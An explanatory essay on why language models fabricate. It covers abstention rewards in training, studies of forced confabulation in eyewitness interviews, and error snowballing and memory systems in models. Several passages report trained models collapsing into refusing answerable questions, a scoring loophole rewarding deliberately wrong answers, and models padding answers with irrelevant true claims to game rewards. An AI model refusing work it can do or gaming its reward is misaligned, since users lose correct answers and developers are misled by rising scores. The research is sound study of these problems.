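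Rewarding abstention also fails if the model almost never abstains before training. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite initially said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time, so the reward had almost nothing to reinforce, and after training with an abstention reward of −0.25 the model never abstained. To avoid this, Jha and colleagues first trained the model on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". With an abstention reward of −0.5, it then abstained on 39% of the problems and solved 35%, compared with 46% before any training.

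Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, obtained much better results with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Their right-or-wrong reward differed only in giving −1 for an abstention. They trained models on one set of factual questions and tested them on that set and three others, with and without retrieved documents. These are Llama 3.1 8B's averages over the four tests, with abstentions calculated from the other two figures.

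| Training | From memory: right, wrong, abstained | With documents: right, wrong, abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1%, 53.1%, 14.8% | 37.7%, 54.1%, 8.2% |
| Worked examples | 24.8%, 75.2%, 0% | 41.1%, 58.9%, 0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7%, 63.3%, 0% | 52.2%, 47.7%, 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0%, 20.5%, 48.5% | 44.4%, 18.8%, 36.8% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that rewards can cause or prevent fabrication, because only the reward differs between them. When the model had documents, changing from the right-or-wrong reward to the three-way reward lowered right answers by 7.8 points and wrong answers by 28.9 points. When it answered from memory, right answers fell by 5.7 points and wrong answers by 42.8. The worked examples contained only right answers, yet they led to the most wrong answers when the model had to rely on memory. This agrees with what Lin and colleagues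 found for biographies.

The added abstentions were mostly appropriate. On a set of questions that almost none of the trained models could answer, the three-way model abstained 84.5% of the time and answered wrongly 15.5% of the time, while the right-or-wrong model answered wrongly nearly every time.

The three-way model also didn't become overly cautious in a subject it was already good at. On school mathematics, it got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. Wei and colleagues compared it with a model trained using an older method, R-Tuning, which teaches a model to reply "I don't know" to every question it got wrong in repeated attempts. The R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of the mathematics problems and got 2.4% right, so it seems not to have learned when to abstain.

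Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining:

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that 0 is best, but their measure of quality subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives abstentions 0, so it favours the reward that scores answers the same way. If an abstention were worth half a point, the third setting would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. A developer could also let the user set the threshold. *TIAR* (2026) describes a reward in which the user gives a risk score t between 0 and 1, and abstaining earns 2t − 1. By the formula above, the threshold is then t.

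### When a model learns to refuse everything

Granite's 100% abstention is an example of a more general danger. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analysed how a penalty for wrong answers can lead a model to refuse questions it can answer.

When a model's average accuracy is below the threshold, it would lose points overall by answering everything, and training risks discouraging it from answering even easy questions. Each wrong answer to a hard question makes the model less likely to answer easy ones too, because the same network handles both.

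The less often the model answers, the less able training is to reverse the trend. If A is the probability that the model answers, the effect of the reward on its tendency to answer is proportional to A(1 − A). This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, because there are then hardly any answers to reward. Developers usually add a penalty that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that the same factor weakens this pull. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so a developer watching it would think training was going well.

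They tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with a mixture of short factual questions hard enough to meet the condition. They tracked 500 questions that the model got right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, its typical probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1% in all three runs. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the model kept answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps and took more than 6,000 to recover.

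The condition also fits Jha and colleagues' results. When Granite had to answer every question, it got 46.8% right. It abstained on most or all questions at the two thresholds above that accuracy, 50% and 65%, but not at the two below it. Qwen3 4B got 67.5% right, which is above all four thresholds, and it never collapsed in this way.

A model with low average accuracy can avoid collapsing into refusing every question. When Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer everything from memory, it got about 35% right on their main test. When they trained it with the three-way reward and its 50% threshold, it still answered a third of the questions and got about three quarters of those right. Che and colleagues suggest that such successes depend on the mix of training questions. In their own experiment, the model had to use its first token to choose whether to answer or refuse, and they haven't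 tested ordinary refusals in free text.

A large penalty may not have the intended effect, because many training programs divide each score by the spread of scores in its group. If 15 of 16 answers are abstentions and one is wrong, the wrong answer gets an adjusted score of about −3.9 whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5. The developer may have intended a threshold of 82%, but once answers become rare, the model trains as if the threshold were 50%. A penalty of 1, as in Wei and colleagues' reward, avoids this problem.

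*KARL* (2026) reports a similar "abstention trap" early in training. It arises when a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, because abstaining then always scores above average. *KARL* proposes a reward that changes with what the model knows as training proceeds. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information. It gives a smaller reward for abstaining on questions that the model can often answer, and adjusts the abstention reward during training to prevent collapse.

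Che and colleagues instead propose requiring the model to answer every question during training and give a confidence c between 0 and 1, then deciding afterwards which answers to show the user. The reward for the confidence is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is highest when c equals the model's true chance of being right.

Used alone, this score has the same loophole as the confidence measure in Humanity's Last Exam. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets the full point, while an honest answer with a 40% chance of being right gets 0.76 on average. Che and colleagues therefore add 2 points for a right answer, which raises the honest answer's average to 1.56.

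With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it answered with enough confidence for the answer to be shown rose from 47% to about 80%. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, the final figures were 94% and 98%. The researchers read the confidence from the network's internal activity, so they don't show that a model could state it reliably in words. The method also still forces the model to answer during training, so it is safe only if the software withholds the doubtful answers.

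### Rewards for accurate long answers

Long answers are rarely all right or all wrong, so they need a different reward. Rewarding factual precision, the obvious choice, favours answers that say very little, in training as in grading.

One of the rewards in Wang and colleagues' experiment gave a point to any answer with no unsupported claims and zero to all others.

| Model and reward | Answers with no unsupported claim | Checklist covered | Claims per answer |
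|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B, untrained | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| Support only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 |

Shorter answers could explain almost all of the DeepSeek model's improvement from 20.6% to 51.2%. If each claim stayed as reliable as before and errors were independent, cutting the number of claims from 19.4 to 8.6 would raise the figure to about 50%. Shorter answers explain only part of Qwen's improvement, since the same calculation predicts 32% and the model reached 41%.

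The combined reward gave 50% of its weight to support, 40% to coverage of the checklist and 10% to whether a judge preferred the answer to the original model's. It improved support and coverage in both models. An answer with one unsupported claim could still earn credit for what it covered, which weakened the incentive to leave things out.

Chen and colleagues didn't use checklists. Their reward for an answer with S supported claims out of T is

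S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μW

The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of this reward. The figures are averages over six sets of requests. The last column shows how often a separate judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

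| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and a little detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The number of supported claims rose in the second row, which seems to contradict the idea that precision alone shortens answers. The extra 1 in the denominator helps explain the rise, because with it the term already rewards detail. A biography whose only claim is true scores 0.5, while one with 45 true claims out of 50 scores 0.88. When an earlier training stage used ordinary precision to choose the best of ten answers as a worked example, supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

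The judge's preferences also revealed that when the reward ignored relevance, the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model that had learned only that Leon Wildes was an immigration lawyer stated this and then added many correct facts about immigration law. The answer contained hardly any information about Wildes, although none of it was fabricated.

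Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the method but did not get the same gains. Precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. They used about a tenth of the original training and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so this is weak evidence against the published result. They also found that the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in an answer, even with the relevance term included.

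They compared this method with four others on one model, and none clearly made it more factual overall. One of the four, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering scores better on average than declining only when the chance of being right is above two thirds. Its published version declined most SimpleQA questions, and its score rose because the measure excluded those questions. When Amatya and colleagues trained it themselves, it collapsed into refusals if they used the released learning rate or skipped the worked examples at the start.

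## Questioning a human witness: the forced-confabulation experiments

Police interviewers sometimes press witnesses for details they never saw, which puts the witnesses in much the same position as a model that isn't allowed to decline. The pressure can make their answers less accurate at the time and can change what they remember weeks later. Psychologists have mostly studied these two effects in separate experiments.

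*Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) uses the case of Paul Ingram to show why the later effect on memory matters. Ingram's two daughters accused him of sexual abuse. Over several months, police officers and his pastor encouraged him to recall the events in repeated interrogations and under hypnosis, and according to the paper, he formed false memories of the abuse. He confessed and received a 20-year prison sentence, but later retracted his confession. So many pressures acted on Ingram at once that the case can't show the effect of inventing answers alone. An experiment can isolate that effect because the researchers know exactly what the witness saw.

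### Deciding what to report

Pansky, Koriat and Goldsmith (2005) describe a witness who is trying to tell the whole truth and nothing but the truth. The witness has to judge which of the things that come to mind are correct, and may leave out something true or report something false.

In 1996, Koriat and Goldsmith divided the task into monitoring, which is judging how likely a possible answer is to be right, and control, which is deciding whether to give it. In free reporting, a witness who isn't sure enough of an answer can say "I don't know", while forced reporting requires an answer to every question.

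Suppose a witness faces ten questions. On four of them, the best answer that comes to mind has a 95% chance of being right, on three it has a 60% chance, and on the last three only a 10% chance. These invented figures show what the witness can expect from different policies:

| Policy | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 10 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 59% |
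| Answer when at least 50% sure | 7 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 80% |
| Answer when at least 90% sure | 4 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 95% |

If the witness drops the three near-hopeless answers, they lose an average of 0.3 right answers and avoid 2.7 wrong ones. If they also drop the 60% answers, they lose another 1.8 right answers and avoid only 1.2 more wrong ones. Koriat and Goldsmith found that people withhold more answers when the penalty for errors is higher.

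The benefit of withholding answers depends on how well the witness can monitor which ones are right. If the witness's confidence were unrelated to accuracy, withholding would remove right and wrong answers in the same proportion, and about 59% of the remaining answers would still be right.

Forced reporting takes away a witness's choice not to answer. An interviewer who hears ten answers then can't tell the reliable ones from the guesses without asking how sure the witness is of each. Insisting on exact details does similar damage, because a witness who would have said that a fight began "some time after eight" may say "8:20" instead.

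All of this concerns how accurate answers are when witnesses give them. Wrong answers would matter less if witnesses remembered which ones were guesses, since they could correct them later. The forced-confabulation experiments test whether witnesses remember this.

### A film, an interview and a later test

Ackil and Zaragoza published the first of these experiments in 1998, with children aged 6 to 7, children aged 8 to 10, and college students. It had three stages:

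1. Everyone watched nine minutes of *Looking for Miracles*, a Disney film about a boy at summer camp. The excerpt included a birthday celebration, a boat trip and a quarrel.
2. An interviewer asked each person about the film. Some questions were about details that clearly never appeared in it. One group had to answer every question and guess when in doubt. The control group had to answer honestly, and only when certain.
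3. After a delay, which is a week in most studies of this kind, everyone took a source test. For each detail, it asked whether they remembered talking about it in the interview and whether they remembered seeing it in the film.

The last step distinguishes a false memory from an accurate memory of giving a false answer. A student who invented a baseball cap should remember talking about one, but has a false memory if they remember seeing it.

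Ackil and Zaragoza found that people in all three age groups later claimed to have seen some of the things they had made up, though the effect was considerably smaller in the college students than in the children. Johannsdottir, Rafnsdottir and colleagues (2021) report in *The Impact of Emotion and Sex on Fabrication and False Memory Formation* that, across later studies, adults accepted their own inventions as true about 20–40% of the time. Most inventions therefore did not become false memories, at least over the delays these studies used.

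The rate is still surprising because the witnesses had been required to make up the false detail themselves, about something they had not seen. In ordinary studies of misleading suggestion, the detail comes from someone else, who might have been right.

### Why people come to believe their own inventions

The usual explanation is source monitoring, the judgement of where a memory came from. Memories don't come with reliable labels such as "film" or "interview", so people infer the source from what a memory is like. Memories of real events tend to contain sights, sounds, feelings and surroundings, while memories of imagined things tend to contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues (2023), in *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*, describe false memories on this account as attribution errors, in which a person mistakes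 something from another source for part of the event.

Inventing an answer can create the features that mislead this judgement. To say what the boy was wearing on his head, a witness may picture him on the boat, try out a few hats and settle on a cap. The witness then has an image of a cap in a scene they really watched. That afternoon, they also remember protesting that there was no hat and having to make one up. Weeks later, the memory of making it up may have faded while the image remains.

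This would explain how a witness can resist at first and later believe the answer. Resistance shows that the witness knows during the interview where the answer came from, but it does not keep the witness from forgetting this later.

Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues also describe fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store the exact details of an event separately from its general meaning, and that the details fade faster. A witness who retains only the gist of a boat trip remembers little that would contradict a plausible detail, such as a cap. The theories agree that delay should make false memories more likely, so finding that it does wouldn't tell us which theory is right.

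Believing that an event happened is also different from remembering it. Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues point out that people believe they were born without remembering it, and that some people have vivid memories of events they no longer believe happened. A single true-or-false question can't show whether a witness who answers "true" about the cap pictures it, merely thinks it likely, or remembers saying "cap" last week and wants to be consistent.

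### When the interviewer approves

An interviewer's friendly reaction can make an invention more convincing. Zaragoza and colleagues tested this in 2001, and Hanba and Zaragoza followed up in 2007. After a forced invention, the interviewer repeated the answer and said either that it was correct or just "O.K."

A week later, the participants who had heard the confirmation had more false memories of their inventions, and were more confident in them, than those who had heard the neutral reply. Hanba and Zaragoza found that these participants also repeated the same invented answer more often, gave it faster and showed less doubt. They would have seemed more credible to anyone who had not heard the first interview. In the 2001 experiments, approval still had effects after one to two months.

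Riesthuis and colleagues found four studies of approval, but only one reported enough detail to calculate an effect size. The direction of the effect seems fairly secure, but its size is uncertain.

These studies mostly tested whether participants would agree to a detail when somebody mentioned it. In two experiments, Rich and colleagues used a harder test. They forced participants to invent events that would have caused something in the film, and a week later asked them to recall freely what had happened. Participants who had received approval included more of their inventions than those given neutral feedback. Approval still had an effect in the second experiment, where the researchers warned participants about the misleading interview before asking them to recall the events. False recall was lower overall with the warning, but the warned and unwarned participants took part in different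 experiments, so the warning may not be the reason.

### Inventing a whole event

In 2008, Chrobak and Zaragoza tested whether people would come to remember an entire event they had been forced to invent, not just a small detail like a cap. In their film, a camp counsellor stood up to make an announcement, lost her balance, fell and knocked food off the table, and the camp leader scolded her. The interviewer told participants that somebody had caused the fall by playing a prank, and made them say what the prank was, who did it and how.

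After one week, the evidence for false memories was weak. On a recognition test, participants who had invented a prank accepted more false events than the control group, but the difference came mainly from people who had not been warned that the interview had included questions about things that never happened. The difference was not reliable among those who had been warned.

After eight weeks, the researchers asked participants to recall the film freely. This time, both the warned and the unwarned groups reported their invented pranks as part of the film. Some of them had rejected the same prank at the one-week test.

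The two tests differed in form as well as timing, which complicates the comparison. However, in 2013 Chrobak and Zaragoza obtained similar results after a six-week delay, using free recall in one experiment and recognition in another, so the change of test probably doesn't explain why the pranks reappeared.

The 2013 experiments also tested Chrobak and Zaragoza's proposal that people are more likely to adopt an invention as a memory if it explains something they really saw. For example, viewers see the counsellor's fall and its consequences, and an invented prank supplies a cause. According to *Mechanisms of eyewitness suggestibility*, participants were especially likely to develop false memories when their inventions helped to explain outcomes they had witnessed.

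Investigators have particular reason to worry about this, because they usually arrive after the outcome and ask about its cause. If a witness saw a man on the ground and an officer asks who pushed him, any name the witness gives would explain why the man was there.

In the prank experiment, though, the interviewer introduced the idea that there had been a prank, and the participants made up only the details. Some of what they later remembered was a suggestion from somebody in authority, and the experiment can't show how much of the false memory they would have developed from hearing about the prank without having to elaborate on it.

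### Forced answers and volunteered answers

Other research suggests that forcing an answer may make it less likely to last. Pezdek, Sperry and Owens (2007), in *Interviewing witnesses*, showed people a video of a crime and asked 16 questions that the video answered and 6 that it did not. One of the unanswerable questions was about the logo on a suspect's shirt, which had no logo. One group had to answer every question, as in the earlier experiments, while the other could say "don't know". A week later, everyone answered the same questions again and could say "don't know".

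In both experiments, participants were less likely to repeat something they had been forced to make up than something they had made up voluntarily. The difference was in the same direction when Riesthuis and colleagues combined nine such comparisons from three studies.

This doesn't mean that forcing is the safer way to interview. People who named a logo when they could have said "don't know" probably half believed in it already. The forced group contains similar people, but also others who were sure there was no logo and named one only because they had to. Their presence lowers the group's average rate of repetition even if forcing doesn't affect memory.

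The total number of false answers also matters, as well as the rate at which people repeat them. The figures below are invented:

| For every 100 unanswerable questions | Invented at first | Repeated a week later | False answers a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't know" not allowed | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| "Don't know" allowed | 40 | 55% | 22 |

The forced inventions are less persistent here, but there are so many more of them that the forced interview leaves nearly twice as many false answers. If people allowed to say "don't know" invented 67 answers instead of 40, the totals would be almost equal. To tell which method is better, we need the number of inventions in the first interview as well as the results of the second.

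That number can be high even when people aren't forced to answer. Johannsdottir and colleagues showed 120 students one of two television scenes and only encouraged them to answer questions they weren't sure about. Four of the questions were about things that never happened, such as what a girl gave her brother in a hallway. Students invented answers to 42% of these after a quiet scene from a school comedy and to 67% after a violent one in which a man accidentally kills a woman. Only 2 of the 60 who saw the violent scene left all four unanswered, compared with 11 of the 60 who saw the quiet one.

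A week later, the interviewer turned each student's own answer into a statement and asked whether it was true. Students who had seen the violent scene accepted more of these false statements as true. Johannsdottir and colleagues attribute both differences to negative emotion. They may be right, but they used only one scene of each kind, and the scenes also differed in plot and characters. The false questions about the killing may just have been easier to answer plausibly. Separating the effect of emotion from the choice of film would require several scenes of each kind.

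Pezdek, Sperry and Owens's participants were also more confident the second time they gave the same answer to an unanswerable question, whether the first answer had been forced or voluntary. Nothing had happened in between to justify the increase, so a witness's growing confidence in a repeated answer may come only from repeating it.

Pezdek, Lam and Sperry (2009), in *Forced confabulation more strongly influences event memory if suggestions are other-generated*, found that details suggested by other people influenced witnesses' memory more than details the witnesses made up themselves. This fits source monitoring, since witnesses have no memory of the effort of making up a detail that someone else supplied. An interviewer who gets no answer and offers "Was it a cap?" may therefore do more harm than one who keeps waiting for the witness to guess.

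### How strong the evidence is

Riesthuis and colleagues carried out the main meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. They found 19 suitable studies and could obtain enough data from 12, with 1,387 participants and 25 separate results. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

g = (average of forced group − average of comparison group) / pooled standard deviation

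The same measure can compare two sets of items instead of two groups of people. A positive value means more false memories after forced invention.

| Results included | Number of results | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25 | 0.61 | 0.21 to 1.00 |
| Forced inventions against controls | 16 | 0.87 | 0.55 to 1.20 |
| Forced against voluntary inventions | 9 | −0.36 | −0.60 to −0.12 |
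| Same people, forced against control items | 7 | 1.12 | 0.55 to 1.70 |
| Different groups of people | 18 | 0.32 | −0.06 to 0.70 |
| Children | 6 | 0.76 | −0.01 to 1.53 |
| Adults | 19 | 0.53 | 0.08 to 0.97 |

An average of 0.61 means that a randomly chosen person from the forced group has about a two-in-three chance of reporting more invented details than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group. But this average mixes two kinds of results, sixteen that test whether forced invention creates more false memories than a control condition and nine that test whether forced inventions last better than voluntary ones. The sixteen average 0.87, which is the better estimate of the effect of forced invention, though it comes from only 308 of the participants.

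Riesthuis and colleagues are cautious about that figure. They note that the effect was large when each person served as their own control, but not statistically significant when the studies compared different groups. In the first design, researchers compare details the person had to invent with false details that first appear in the final test. These two kinds of detail differ both in whether the person invented them and in whether anyone had asked about them before.

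This is a serious objection because a question with a false premise, such as "What did the girl give her brother?", can mislead people by itself. In two studies, people who were free not to answer later responded more often to unanswerable questions they had heard before than to new ones. Otgaar, Howe and colleagues (2014) ran one of these studies with children aged 6 to 8, children aged 10 to 12, and adults. One group could decline to answer, one had to answer everything, and one had to make false denials. Forced invention produced false memories in the youngest children but not in the older children or adults.

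The weak result for different groups is less damaging than it looks, however, because that row includes all nine comparisons with voluntary inventions. They make up half of its 18 results and pull the average down. If every result counted equally, the other nine would average between 0.7 and 1.0, depending on which published average one starts from. This calculation is crude because the meta-analysis weights studies differently, but it doesn't suggest that the effect disappears. A separate analysis of the other nine results would help.

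In the nine comparisons with voluntary inventions, the researchers left out people who had said "don't know" in the first interview, since they had no invention to repeat. Riesthuis and colleagues object that these people would best show what forcing does, because they heard the same questions and invented nothing.

Results also vary widely from study to study. Riesthuis and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could lie between −0.84 and 2.05. Without the comparisons with voluntary inventions, the range is still −0.18 to 1.93. Forced invention clearly can create false memories, but nobody can predict with much confidence how often it will do so in a particular interview.

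The meta-analysis doesn't resolve the effect of age either. Riesthuis and colleagues report a significant effect in adults but not in children, yet the children's average effect is larger and its interval only just includes zero. The children's average comes from three studies, which don't include the 1998 experiment because its data were unavailable. The meta-analysis also found no difference between short and long delays, but only one of its studies waited longer than a week, so it was unlikely to detect what Chrobak and Zaragoza found at eight weeks.

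Selective publication could also have inflated the average if journals rejected studies that found no effect. The researchers' tests showed no sign of this. One test estimated that 89% of all results, published or not, should be statistically significant, close to the 91% that were. But the interval around that estimate was 27% to 99%, so the test could have missed substantial selective publication. Riesthuis and colleagues call for a direct replication of the 1998 experiment, with its methods and analysis registered in advance.

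### Lies that cause forgetting

Some research on lying seems to point the other way, because people who lie about an event can later remember less of it. Battista and Otgaar (2022), in *Research on the Effects of Lying on Memory*, reviewed 70 articles and found that the effect on memory depends on the kind of lie.

People who falsely deny that something happened tend to forget having discussed it. In a typical experiment, participants see pictures or a video, deny certain details in an interview and later answer honestly. They are then less likely than truthful participants to remember that the interviewer asked about those details. Their memory of the event itself is usually unaffected, although a few studies found that it was also impaired when the denial took more effort or emotional involvement.

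People who pretend to have forgotten a crime later recall it less well. If they keep the lie simple ("I do not remember what happened"), they mostly leave things out. If they add an excuse, such as having been busy with a child, they also report things that didn't happen.

Invention mainly adds false material. Some evidence for this comes from experiments other than the forced-confabulation studies. In these, people made up a false account of an event they had said was unlikely ever to have happened to them. Weeks later, about 15% of them believed more strongly that it had happened.

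These findings are compatible, because inventing a detail gives a person something new to remember, while denying one doesn't. Battista and Otgaar describe a theory that explains the pattern by mental effort, in which denial is the least demanding kind of lie and invention is the most demanding. Lack of practice may also contribute, because a person who pretends to remember nothing doesn't go over the real event.

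In most experiments, the participant is a bystander who watches a video. In 2022, Riesthuis and colleagues studied people who had played the offender in a mock crime, and found that inventing answers could lead to forgetting. This result doesn't fit as well with the others, and it suggests that findings about witnesses may not apply to suspects, who are often under the most pressure to answer.

### What an interviewer can do

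Riesthuis and colleagues advise police to avoid closed and suggestive questions and never to force people to answer questions they can't. They recommend open questions, which earlier research found to produce longer, more detailed and more accurate reports. "What did she give him?" assumes there was a gift, but a witness who hears "Tell me what happened in the hallway" doesn't have to mention one. Open questions let witnesses decide what to report, which protects accuracy in the way Koriat and Goldsmith described.

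Interviewers should also avoid praising answers. Saying "That's right" is a natural way to encourage a nervous witness, but an interviewer who wasn't there can't know whether the answer is right. Thanking the witness for trying, whatever the answer, encourages them without confirming what they said.

The experiments give some support for telling witnesses that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. In Pezdek, Sperry and Owens's research, many participants who had that option invented nothing in the first interview, so it works at least some of the time. But the people who still invent answers are inclined to believe them, and those inventions are the most likely to last. When a witness gives a specific answer, the interviewer can therefore still ask whether they saw what they describe or are working it out.

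The drawback of this permission is that some witnesses will say "I don't know" when the answer that came to mind was right, as the witness in the first table would on the questions with a 60% chance. Interviewers can recover some of the lost information by inviting vaguer answers ("roughly when?") or asking witnesses how sure they are. One widely used American interview script for children also has them practise saying "I don't know" by asking a question they can't possibly answer, such as the name of the interviewer's dog.

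Whether to ask a witness for guesses also depends on the stage of an investigation. Detectives looking for a missing person may want every guess, because they can check a wrong lead and discard it. But the witness may later remember the wrong guess as fact. If a guess is worth having, the interviewer should first take a free account, then ask for guesses separately, and record both in full. Two months later, the recording may be the only way to tell that the witness originally said there was no cap.

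## After the answer: whether inventions are later taken as fact

A witness who invents a baseball cap under pressure may, two months later, remember having seen it. A language model can't develop a false memory in this way, because answering a question doesn't change its weights. If it invents a reference in one conversation, it may invent the same reference in a new one, but the first conversation doesn't affect how likely that is.

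An invention can still reappear in later answers if something outside the model's weights preserves it. The model's input for each reply includes the current conversation, software may save notes from one conversation for use in the next, and a developer may later train a new model on text that contains the invention.

### Later in the same conversation

In 2023, Zhang, Press and colleagues tested whether models produce false explanations to support their own wrong answers (*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*). They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions that were too hard to answer in one step, such as whether a number was prime or whether a series of flights connected two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then explained. If the first word was wrong, a false explanation usually followed. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 was not prime because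 it was 13 times 745, but that product is 9,685.

The researchers then asked the same model about each false claim in a new session. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The researchers called the effect snowballing because an early mistake leads the model to make others it would not otherwise make. The percentages may be too high, since the factors and flights they asked about were all wrong and a model inclined to answer "no" would have done well. Asking the models to reason before answering eliminated the errors on one set of questions and greatly reduced them on the other two, which suggests that much of the problem came from having to give the answer first.

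Newer models also have trouble correcting their own errors. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Given "1 + 1 is 3" from the user, a model would explain that the answer was 2, but when the same words appeared as its own reply, it stopped there. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average "blind spot" was 64.5%. A model that corrected 60% of the user's errors but only 21% of identical errors of its own would have a blind spot of about that size. Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error.

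These errors were planted and were mostly in arithmetic and reasoning. Tsui took errors that models had made naturally, including factual ones, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A model that invents a birth date because it never learned the real one has nothing to check the date against, no matter who seems to have written it.

Past errors can also make new ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total over many turns. They then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more wrong answers there were, the less accurately the models did the next addition, even though starting from a wrong total did not count against them. Larger models had the same problem. Qwen3 models that reasoned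 before each answer did not, and their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

A model can redo an addition, but it can't work out whether a book exists. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, studied references in conversations of three turns, with an instruction at every turn to cite sources for factual claims. In the three subjects that relied on citations, error rates rose from turn to turn. The researchers suggest that models build on their earlier mistakes. However, in the research questions for which they counted repeats, most false references from the first turn never reappeared:

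| Model | False references in the first turn | Repeated later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 152 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 223 | 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 3.9% |

Reasoning was associated with fewer repeats in GPT-5.2 but more in GPT-5, so it doesn't seem to help with references as it did with the running totals. The later questions may also have been harder because they followed up on details of earlier answers. Error rates fell in programming conversations, where the questions became narrower.

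### Why one false date did so little harm

Snowballing seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a falsified first sentence barely affected the rest of a biography. The results probably differ because later text has to justify some errors but not others. If a model says that a prime number isn't prime, it has to give a factor to support the claim, and any factor it gives will be false. A biography that gives Harrison Ford's birth year as 1943 instead of 1942 can still list his films correctly.

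Other evidence fits this explanation. *PHRBench* (2026) tested 18 models on science and programming questions, adding either a true or a false statement relevant to the problem. Average accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower with the false statement than with the true one, and GPT-5.2's fell from 61.6% to 44.7%. Some of the gap may exist because the true statements helped. The experimenters also wrote the false statements themselves, so the test shows the effect of a relevant false statement regardless of who invented it.

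The statistics on biographies and other long answers conflict less than they seem to. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that an unsupported claim made the next claim more likely to be unsupported, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues reported a correlation of only about 0.1 between neighbouring claims, but this effect is no weaker. If 9% of claims are false overall, a correlation of 0.1 means that about 18% of the claims after a false one are false, compared with 8% of those after a true one, a factor of 2.2.

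Both studies found that errors cluster, but they differ on whether one error causes the next. Chakrabarti used a stronger model to guide a weaker one's choice of words after its first unsupported claim, which cut later unsupported claims by 35% to 74%. The method held the average disagreement between the two models constant so that the stronger model would not simply supply its knowledge. But it still steered the weaker model away from words on which the two disagreed unusually strongly, which might reduce errors even if one did not cause the next. The falsified birth date is a more direct test, though of only one kind of error. The results suggest that an invention mainly causes errors in statements that depend on it, and that much of the remaining clustering occurs because the model has poor knowledge of parts of a subject.

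### Notes saved for the next conversation

Some assistants and agents save notes about the user or the task, and software adds the relevant ones to later prompts. An invention in the notes can then carry over into later conversations. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested six such memory systems on long, machine-written conversations with 20 simulated users.

In one example, the assistant recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user thanks it and mentions "Linda and Joseph", but the system saves Mark. The researchers planted 2,648 false statements of this general kind, which the assistant made and the user never confirmed. A good system would leave them out. These are the results for four of the systems on the shorter conversations:

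| System | True facts saved | Planted falsehoods left out | Later changes recorded correctly | Later changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74% | 45% | 62% | 37% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 57% | 26% | 74% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 52% | 16% | 82% |
| Memobase | 15% | 81% | 5% | 94% |

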